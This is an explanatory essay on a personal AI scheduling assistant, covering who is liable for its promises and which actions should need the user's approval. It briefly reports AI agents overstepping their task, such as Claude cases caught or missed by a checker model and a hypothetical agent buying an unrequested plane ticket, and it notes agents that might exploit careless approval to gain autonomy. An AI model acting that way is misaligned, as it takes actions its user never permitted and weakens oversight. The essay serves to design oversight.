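One approach is to treat everything the assistant says as Dana's own statement. The other is to ask what the client's office could reasonably believe she had allowed, as with a human secretary. Under either approach, Dana is responsible if the assistant accepts Thursday against her instructions, but she probably isn't bound if it offers the client a free year of work, because contract law doesn't let people take advantage of an offer they must know is a mistake. The approaches differ if the assistant offers a 10% discount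 to make up for the trouble. That offer is believable, so Dana would owe the discount under the first approach. She might not owe it under the second, because few people would expect a scheduling assistant to set prices.

The second answer seems fairer when the office knows what kind of software it is dealing with. An assistant that says at the start that it is an AI and can only arrange times therefore protects Dana as well as informing the other person. The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which applies only where a country has enacted it, combines the two answers. An automated system's action counts as the action of the person using it. Under an optional rule, however, the other side can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user couldn't have expected it.

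The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also has a rule on errors, but it would protect the client's office. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the result if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must report it promptly, return anything she received and not have benefited. A receptionist who types the eleventh instead of the twelfth into the assistant's booking form can probably undo the booking if the form never shows her the date again. The rule concerns electronic records, so it fits forms and messages better than spoken mistakes on the phone.

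If Dana's assistant makes the mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake. Courts rarely release someone from a contract because of her own side's error unless the other party knew or should have known about it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on what a chatbot tells people is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

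The tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It saw no reason a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

This decision doesn't bind other courts, and it was about negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on), not authority to make a contract. An airline also has more opportunity to check its chatbot than Dana has to check a product she subscribes to. But the point about checking still applies, because a client's office that hears "Thursday is fine" from her assistant is unlikely to call Dana to confirm.

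California has since passed a law barring the argument that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was partly to blame. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled whether a personal AI assistant's promise binds its user.

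### A time, a fee and an apology

Agreeing to a call time usually doesn't bind Dana legally. A contract generally requires each side to give or promise something in return, and people who schedule a call rarely mean to create legal duties. But if the client already pays for Dana's time under a contract, missing the call may breach it.

A promise can also become enforceable because someone relied on it. If the client buys a plane ticket because the assistant promised an in-person meeting on Thursday, an American court may make Dana pay for it if it would be unjust not to. She can reduce this risk by correcting the error quickly, because the client will probably not have booked anything within an hour of the promise.

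A cancellation fee is more likely to bind Dana. Suppose the assistant books a dentist, the receptionist mentions a $50 fee for cancelling less than a day ahead, and the assistant agrees. Dana probably owes the $50 if she cancels late, even if she had forbidden the assistant to accept fees, since the dentist couldn't have known that. She probably doesn't owe it if the dentist first mentioned the fee after the booking. American courts also refuse to enforce a fee that punishes the customer instead of roughly covering the business's loss. Google's approach of ending the call when a business asks for something outside the plan would protect Dana here.

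An apology doesn't create a contract, but it can be used as evidence. "Sorry for the trouble" is harmless, but "Sorry, Dana should have sent the figures on Monday" admits a fault that the client could quote in a later dispute. Some places, including British Columbia and Ontario, don't let courts treat an apology as an admission of fault, while many American states protect apologies only in limited settings such as medicine. It is also unsettled whether a court would treat the software's words as Dana's own admission. The assistant should therefore apologise for inconvenience and leave questions of fault to Dana. Evidence isn't a concern with Sam, but a second postponement may call for an apology from Dana herself, and Sam may take it badly if it turns out that software wrote it.

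If Dana works for a company, these commitments mostly bind the company, and only within the limits of her own authority. She can't authorize her assistant to agree to anything she couldn't agree to herself.

### Who should pay for a mistake

When an assistant makes a costly promise by mistake, the law has to determine who is liable to the client and who ultimately bears the loss. A human secretary who exceeds her authority may have to compensate her employer or the person she misled. Software has no money to pay compensation, so the user, the provider or the client bears the loss.

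There is a good case for holding the user to what her assistant agrees to. Dana chose the assistant, benefits from it and decides what it may do. Only she knows which calls are routine and which could lose her an important account, and the client's office can't see her settings. If she could disown whatever her assistant agreed to, she could keep the agreements that turned out well and blame the software for the rest, and sensible clients would stop dealing with assistants.

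However, Dana has little control over the assistant's errors. An employer can interview and train a secretary and notice when she is careless, but Dana can't inspect a language model, and an update may change its behaviour overnight. She can set limits on what it does, but it may exceed them and accept the fee anyway.

The provider can do more about such errors because it sees failures across all its users, can fix the software and can spread the losses. If one call in 500 ends with a wrongly accepted $40 fee, the provider could cover the losses by charging 8 cents more per call. Otherwise, the affected user pays the full $40. Providers' terms often limit what they owe to a small sum, such as what the customer paid over the past year, which gives them less reason to prevent these errors.

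Providers can reply that they don't know how much money is at stake in each promise the assistant makes. They can insure against $40 fees, but a missed call might lose the user a client worth a million dollars. A provider liable for that loss might forbid useful calls or have the assistant ask the user about everything. Some errors also come from the user, who may have given vague instructions or approved a bad plan without reading it.

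Existing law gives Dana only limited help against the provider. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a cancellation fee. In the United States, a federal court in California has let job applicants sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. The case concerns discrimination law, and the court hasn't made a final decision on liability, but another court could use similar reasoning to hold the company that runs an assistant responsible for what it does.

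Dana should probably be liable to the client, and the provider should reimburse her if the assistant departed from her instructions. That way the client deals only with her and doesn't have to find out whose software failed. The provider should pay if, for example, Dana had told the assistant never to accept a fee and it accepted one, but she should pay if she had let it accept any reasonable terms. The client should bear the loss only if it knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

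This works only if somebody can prove what the instructions were. The assistant should record each permission with its date, the caller's words and the assistant's reply. Dana should be able to download this record, because otherwise the company she would be claiming against has the only copy.

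## Which decisions a person should still approve

If Dana has to keep the promises her assistant makes, she should decide beforehand which ones it may make without her. She can't list every possible action, because the assistant handles messages that nobody foresaw. But she can give it a few tests to apply to any action before it goes ahead:

1. Can the assistant undo the action, including its effects on other people?
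2. Does it cost a third party time, money or trouble?
3. Does it reveal anything private about Dana or somebody else?
4. Does it promise Dana's money or time?
5. Does it put one person ahead of another?
6. Has Dana clearly asked for it?

The safe answers are yes to the first and last questions and no to the other four. If all six answers are safe, the assistant can go ahead. If any answer is unsafe, it should ask Dana unless she has already given permission for that kind of action. It should leave a few decisions entirely to her, because they depend on things only she knows or because the other person ought to hear from her.

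These tests are a rough substitute for the expected-value rule, which needs estimates that language models often get wrong. An assistant can tell quite reliably whether a change will send Sam an email, but it has much more trouble estimating how likely Dana is to want that.

The assistant also has to check the plan as a whole, because steps that are harmless individually can add up to a problem. In the Electric Elves experiment, one assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, and each delay seemed reasonable.

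### "It is only a calendar entry"

Some calendar changes need approval even though anyone can change them back, because restoring the calendar doesn't undo the effects on other people. Suppose that at 10:00 the assistant cancels Dana's one-to-one with Sam, and at 10:20 Dana restores it. Her calendar is exactly as it was, but Sam read the cancellation at 10:05 and promised the hour to a colleague at 10:10, so the restored meeting clashes with the new one. Even if Sam had no other use for the hour, Sam would still know that the meeting nearly slipped again.

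Restoring a cancelled meeting fixes the calendar, but it doesn't undo what people have learned or done in the meantime. A cancellation is fully reversible only until somebody reads the notice, and the assistant usually can't tell when that happens. Turning off the notification doesn't solve the problem, because an attendee might then turn up for a meeting that no longer exists.

OpenAI classifies sending an email, spending money and deleting files as side effects in its rules for models. It also prefers actions the model can reverse by itself to ones that leave the user with work to do. By that standard, cancelling Sam's meeting is hard to reverse even if Sam is forgiving, because Dana would have to apologise.

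Sometimes even the calendar entry can't come back. If the assistant gives up a clinic appointment, another patient may take it within minutes.

### Twelve actions sorted

The table applies the tests to Dana's assistant. It assumes that she has given no permissions beyond those it mentions.

| Action | What the assistant should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up when Dana is free on Thursday | Act silently | It changes nothing and nobody else learns of it |
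| Put a private hold on Thursday at 16:00 | Act silently | The assistant can remove it, and it promises nothing |
| Tell the client's office that it will pass the message on | Act and tell | It promises only what the assistant can do, but Dana should know what the office heard |
| Accept an invitation that fits a rule Dana wrote | Act and tell | Her rule permits it, but it commits an hour of her time |
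| Move her focus time to later the same day | Act and tell | It affects only Dana, who may have planned her morning around it |
| Offer the client Thursday at 16:00 | Ask first | It promises her time, and the client may accept at once |
| Postpone Sam's one-to-one for the client | Ask first | It puts the client ahead of Sam, who can't unread the message |
| Book a dentist who charges $50 for late cancellation | Ask first | It promises her money |
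| Tell a caller why she is busy at 15:00 | Ask first | It may reveal whom she is seeing |
| Decide whether a medical appointment can wait | Leave to the user | Only Dana knows how urgent it is |
| Decline a meeting with her manager | Leave to the user | The refusal could affect her job, and the wording matters |
| Apologise to Sam for a second postponement | Leave to the user | The apology means little unless it comes from Dana |

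The assistant can still help with the decisions it leaves to Dana. It can find out when the clinic has its next opening or draft the reply to her manager, but it shouldn't recommend an answer and wait for her to tap to approve it.

The assistant should tell the user what it has done mainly so that she can catch errors. If it moves her focus time to an hour when she has to collect her daughter, she will notice in a report, but only if the report is short enough to read. The assistant should therefore leave out the free times it looked up and report its other actions together once or twice a day.

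A different user would need a different table. A dentist's automated receptionist is there to offer patients times such as Thursday at 16:00, so the dentist gives permission for this on the first day. Dana could do the same for the counter-offer by telling her assistant that it may offer clients any free hour between 9:00 and 17:00, which would move that row from "ask first" to "act and tell". Postponing Sam is much harder to permit in advance, because the right answer depends on what has already happened to the meeting.

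### Harder cases

**Sam's second postponement** fails five of the six tests and passes the sixth, on privacy, if the assistant doesn't name the client. The assistant should ask Dana before it asks Sam whether Monday would do. Sam reports to Dana and may find it hard to refuse, and he would learn from the question that the meeting is at risk again. Dana needs to know that Sam has already waited once and that the client might accept 16:00. If she still chooses to postpone, she should write to Sam herself.

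**A medical appointment** is easy to protect from a client's request for the same time. If Dana were due at a hospital on Thursday at 15:00, the assistant could tell the client's office only that she isn't free then. The decision is harder if the hospital calls to offer an earlier date that clashes with the client call and will go to another patient if nobody accepts it. The assistant can't judge how urgent the treatment is, so it should try to reach Dana at once and meanwhile ask the hospital to hold both dates until she has chosen. If the hospital won't, the assistant should keep the old date unless Dana has said she wants an earlier one. Because Dana may be sharing her screen in a workshop, the message to her should say no more than "Please call me about an appointment."

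**Declining a superior** raises questions of both authority and honesty. Suppose Dana has a rule that declines every meeting during her focus time, and her manager invites her to one. The rule literally covers the invitation, but she may not have been thinking of her manager when she wrote it, so the assistant should hold the reply and ask her. If Dana decides not to go, she might want to invent another engagement as an excuse. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell any white lies, even to spare somebody's feelings. Claude may keep a reason to itself, so it could draft "Dana can't join on Thursday", but Dana would have to write the false excuse herself.

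**A caller in distress** is the one case where asking for approval first would be wrong. A caller who wants to reschedule may start crying, or mention that she has just crashed her car. The assistant should stop discussing the calendar, make clear that it is an AI, and ring Dana even if she is in a workshop. If a life may be in danger, it should tell the caller to contact the emergency services immediately. Claude gives its users this emergency advice by default, and Anthropic doesn't let the company deploying Claude switch that off. The caller isn't the user, but Anthropic also asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of other people in the conversation. A false alarm interrupts Dana for a minute, which is far less serious than failing to respond to a real emergency.

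However, the assistant shouldn't grant a caller anything else because they sound distressed. "I'm her mother and it's an emergency, where is she?" is an effective way to get information out of a secretary, and it would probably work on a helpful language model too. The assistant can try every number it has for Dana without telling the caller where she is.

**Decisions that rely on permission given for another purpose** are the easiest to overlook. Suppose Dana had flu in March and told the assistant to move whatever it needed to. In November, the assistant uses that instruction, which it still has on record, to postpone her meeting with Sam. Her words cover the move, but she gave the permission so that she could stay in bed while she was ill. The assistant should ask her before it postpones the meeting.

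Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers, in place of a human approver. When the checker let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked Claude to clean up some proposed changes, which doesn't permit it to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

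Recording a purpose and an end date with each permission is safer. The assistant can also cite the permission each time it uses it, for example, "I moved this under your rule from 3 March." Dana, who made that rule because she had the flu, would see at once that it was still in effect after she had recovered.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before a long task, covering which parts of the task the model may take on, which side effects the user accepts, and when the model must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants flights, a hotel and transfers for a business trip. The model lists what it will book, with a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm the whole list once. It must then stay within the scope, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

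OpenAI recommends storing the scope as a structured record, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. Dana's record might let the assistant offer clients free hours until the end of the month, but forbid it to spend money or change one-to-ones. Software can easily check the date and the spending. Protecting one-to-ones is harder because the software has to recognise them, and some people give them calendar titles such as "coffee".

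A scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. Anthropic also considers it a fault if Claude checks in more than a simple task requires, but it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even when somebody asks for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, similarly calls for the model to fill in missing details itself but carefully control its effects on the world.

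Both companies want fewer questions about details and more care about consequences. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle Dana's case. Postponing the meeting with Sam is partly irreversible but not at all severe, so a model could reasonably ask first or go ahead. OpenAI comes closest to protecting Sam, because it asks for the approach that least disrupts both the user and other people, and forbids the model to message a colleague on its own initiative to resolve a problem between the colleague and the user.

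Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but it accepts that rules work better when errors would be serious, when judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Callers who want a meeting slot have that incentive, which is an argument for Dana to write her own rules instead of relying on the model's training.

### Five levels of autonomy

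Researchers have graded automation for decades. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role the user plays. Applied to the voicemail, they look like this:

| Level | Dana's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Dana decides what to do, and the assistant looks up free times when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The assistant drafts a plan, Dana edits it, and they divide the work: she writes to Sam and it writes to the client |
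| 3 | Consultant | The assistant runs the job but asks what matters to her, such as whether Sam can wait |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant decides to postpone Sam and asks her for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant moves both meetings, and Dana can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without its user, and they treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very good model ask before every step, or safely let a mediocre one work alone on a simple task.

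The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most to Sam. At level 3, Dana says what she cares about before the assistant chooses, while at level 4 she gets a finished proposal, and "yes" is the easiest answer. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but they list three open problems: users may approve without thinking, an agent whose goals differ from the user's may exploit this to gain more autonomy, and an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The six tests are meant to help the assistant recognise those actions.

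The assistant's level should depend on the task. Dana's could work at level 5 when it looks up free times and at level 3 when it deals with Sam. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for this by separating whether an agent may take an action from how independently it may do so. An assistant could be allowed to postpone one-to-ones only with approval each time, but to accept certain invitations on its own within set limits.

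*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. This is a reasonable default, but the level alone is a poor guide to risk. An assistant that reads the calendar at level 5 can do less damage than one that emails clients at level 4. The levels also describe only the user's involvement, so they don't cover Sam's.

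To find out which level suits an agent, Feng and colleagues propose a test that starts without any help from the user. If the agent doesn't succeed often enough, the user begins to approve or reject its actions, then gives advice, and becomes more involved until it does. A developer could run this test on a copy of a calendar. But the measure of success would have to include how Sam was treated, or the test would overstate how much autonomy suits the agent.

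### Enforcing the boundary

A model can overlook a rule, so the software around it has to enforce that rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, places approval checkpoints in the "harness", the program that turns a model's output into actions. At a checkpoint, the harness can hold back a tool call until Dana agrees.

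The strictest limit is read-only access to the user's calendar, which ChatPRD recommends, along with rejecting any login screen that asks for more. The agent gets its own email address and calendar. When the user forwards it a single email about an event, the agent creates the event in its own calendar and invites her. If the agent makes a mistake, she can decline the invitation, and the agent can delete the event without changing any of her own. Because the invitation comes from the agent's address, everyone can also see who sent it.

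This works well for adding events but not for moving them. Dana owns both the client call and Sam's one-to-one, so she would have to move them herself. The assistant is the organiser of any event it creates, so she might have to ask it to move a meeting it created for her.

With drafts, the assistant writes the message and Dana sends it. Drafts suit a reply to her manager, where she cares about every word, but they go out of date. If she sends an offer of 16:00 three hours after the assistant wrote it, somebody else may have taken the slot, so the software should check the calendar again when she presses "send".

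For a simple change, a confirmation is quicker than a draft. It should list everyone affected and the exact change, and the user's approval should cover only that change. If the user approves Monday at 11:00 for Sam and the assistant then tries to book 14:00, the harness should block the booking and ask again.

With delayed sending, the message goes out after, say, ten minutes unless Dana stops it. That suits actions in the "act and tell" group. It would be a poor substitute for asking her about Sam, because during a workshop she may not look at her phone before the message goes out.

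The user needs logs to find or prove a mistake, though logs don't prevent one. OpenAI wants its models to document what they have done and how to reverse it. For a rescheduled meeting, a useful entry would list the calendar change and everyone who has received a message about it.

A second model can also approve some actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, since the user can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the second model. It sees what the user wrote and the action Claude is attempting, but not Claude's explanations or the documents Claude has read, so neither can persuade it to approve the action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude stops and a person has to step in.

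The calendar equivalent of the project folder would be the entries that only Dana can see. The checker would get her instructions and the proposed change, but not the voicemail. If she hadn't asked to move anything, it should refuse to postpone Sam's meeting, however persuasive the caller was.

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions that Claude Code took for its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases in which Claude had gone too far. Because there were only 52 of these cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the checker may be worse than a person who reads every request carefully.

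### Approving everything or reporting afterwards

Dana could avoid most of this sorting by approving every action herself. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defends keeping a person involved in what agents do, because instructions are often ambiguous and a person can clear them up before the agent acts on a wrong guess. Involving a person in the decision also makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

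Approving everything would take Dana only five minutes a day, at 20 approvals of 15 seconds each, but she might stop checking carefully. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests and, over time, stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't prove this, because perhaps 93% of the requests deserved a yes. To measure carelessness, a developer would have to include some requests known to be wrong in a trial and count how often people approve them. Zou and colleagues complain that tests of such systems often ignore how much time and effort the systems demand of people.

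If Dana approves postponing Sam's meeting without reading the request, she becomes responsible for a decision she didn't really make.

Alternatively, the assistant can act first and report afterwards. This saves her the most work and lets her judge real results instead of proposals, but the report helps only if she can still correct what the assistant did. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A calendar assistant's mistakes will probably be less dramatic, but they become permanent much sooner, because Sam may read a cancellation within a minute.

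The best data on how people's approval habits change come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers built on Claude. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, new users did so about 20% of the time, and those with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

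Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they did so especially in complex tasks. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. The end of step-by-step approval probably explains part of the increase, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting.

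People may have learned to trust the agent and supervise it better, but the figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that some users may have been changing the settings to match preferences they already had. People for whom the tool worked badly may also have given up long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could reflect a better model or less attention.

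The study also mainly concerns coding, where programmers have advantages that Dana lacks. Reid and colleagues explain that agents do unusually well at software because a program can check the result and errors show up quickly. A programmer who runs the tests may find a mistake before anyone else uses the code. Dana has no similar way to find out that she has postponed the wrong person's meeting. Programmers are also often at the screen while the agent works, whereas Dana uses an assistant so that she can be somewhere else.

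*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that most of the agents' actions were low-risk and that Anthropic would rather make it easy for people to intervene than impose rigid controls. That approach is probably right for private holds and focus time. But Dana has to intervene before a message to Sam goes out, and the assistant can most reliably give her that chance by asking her first.

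Sorting the actions first makes each question more worth reading. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a checker as accurate as Anthropic's sends Dana only the ones it would block. She would get about 12 questions instead of 1,000, and eight of them would concern a harmful action. The checker would still miss two harmful actions, so anything in the "ask first" group should go to her even when the checker wouldn't block it.

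Dana can start with a long "ask first" list and shorten it as she learns what she always approves. If she finds after a month that she agreed to every counter-offer within working hours, she might give the assistant standing permission to accept them, with an end date. She should be slower to do this for actions that affect other people, because her approvals show only that she was satisfied. Before she lets the assistant move one-to-ones without asking her, she should ask Sam how the last few changes went.
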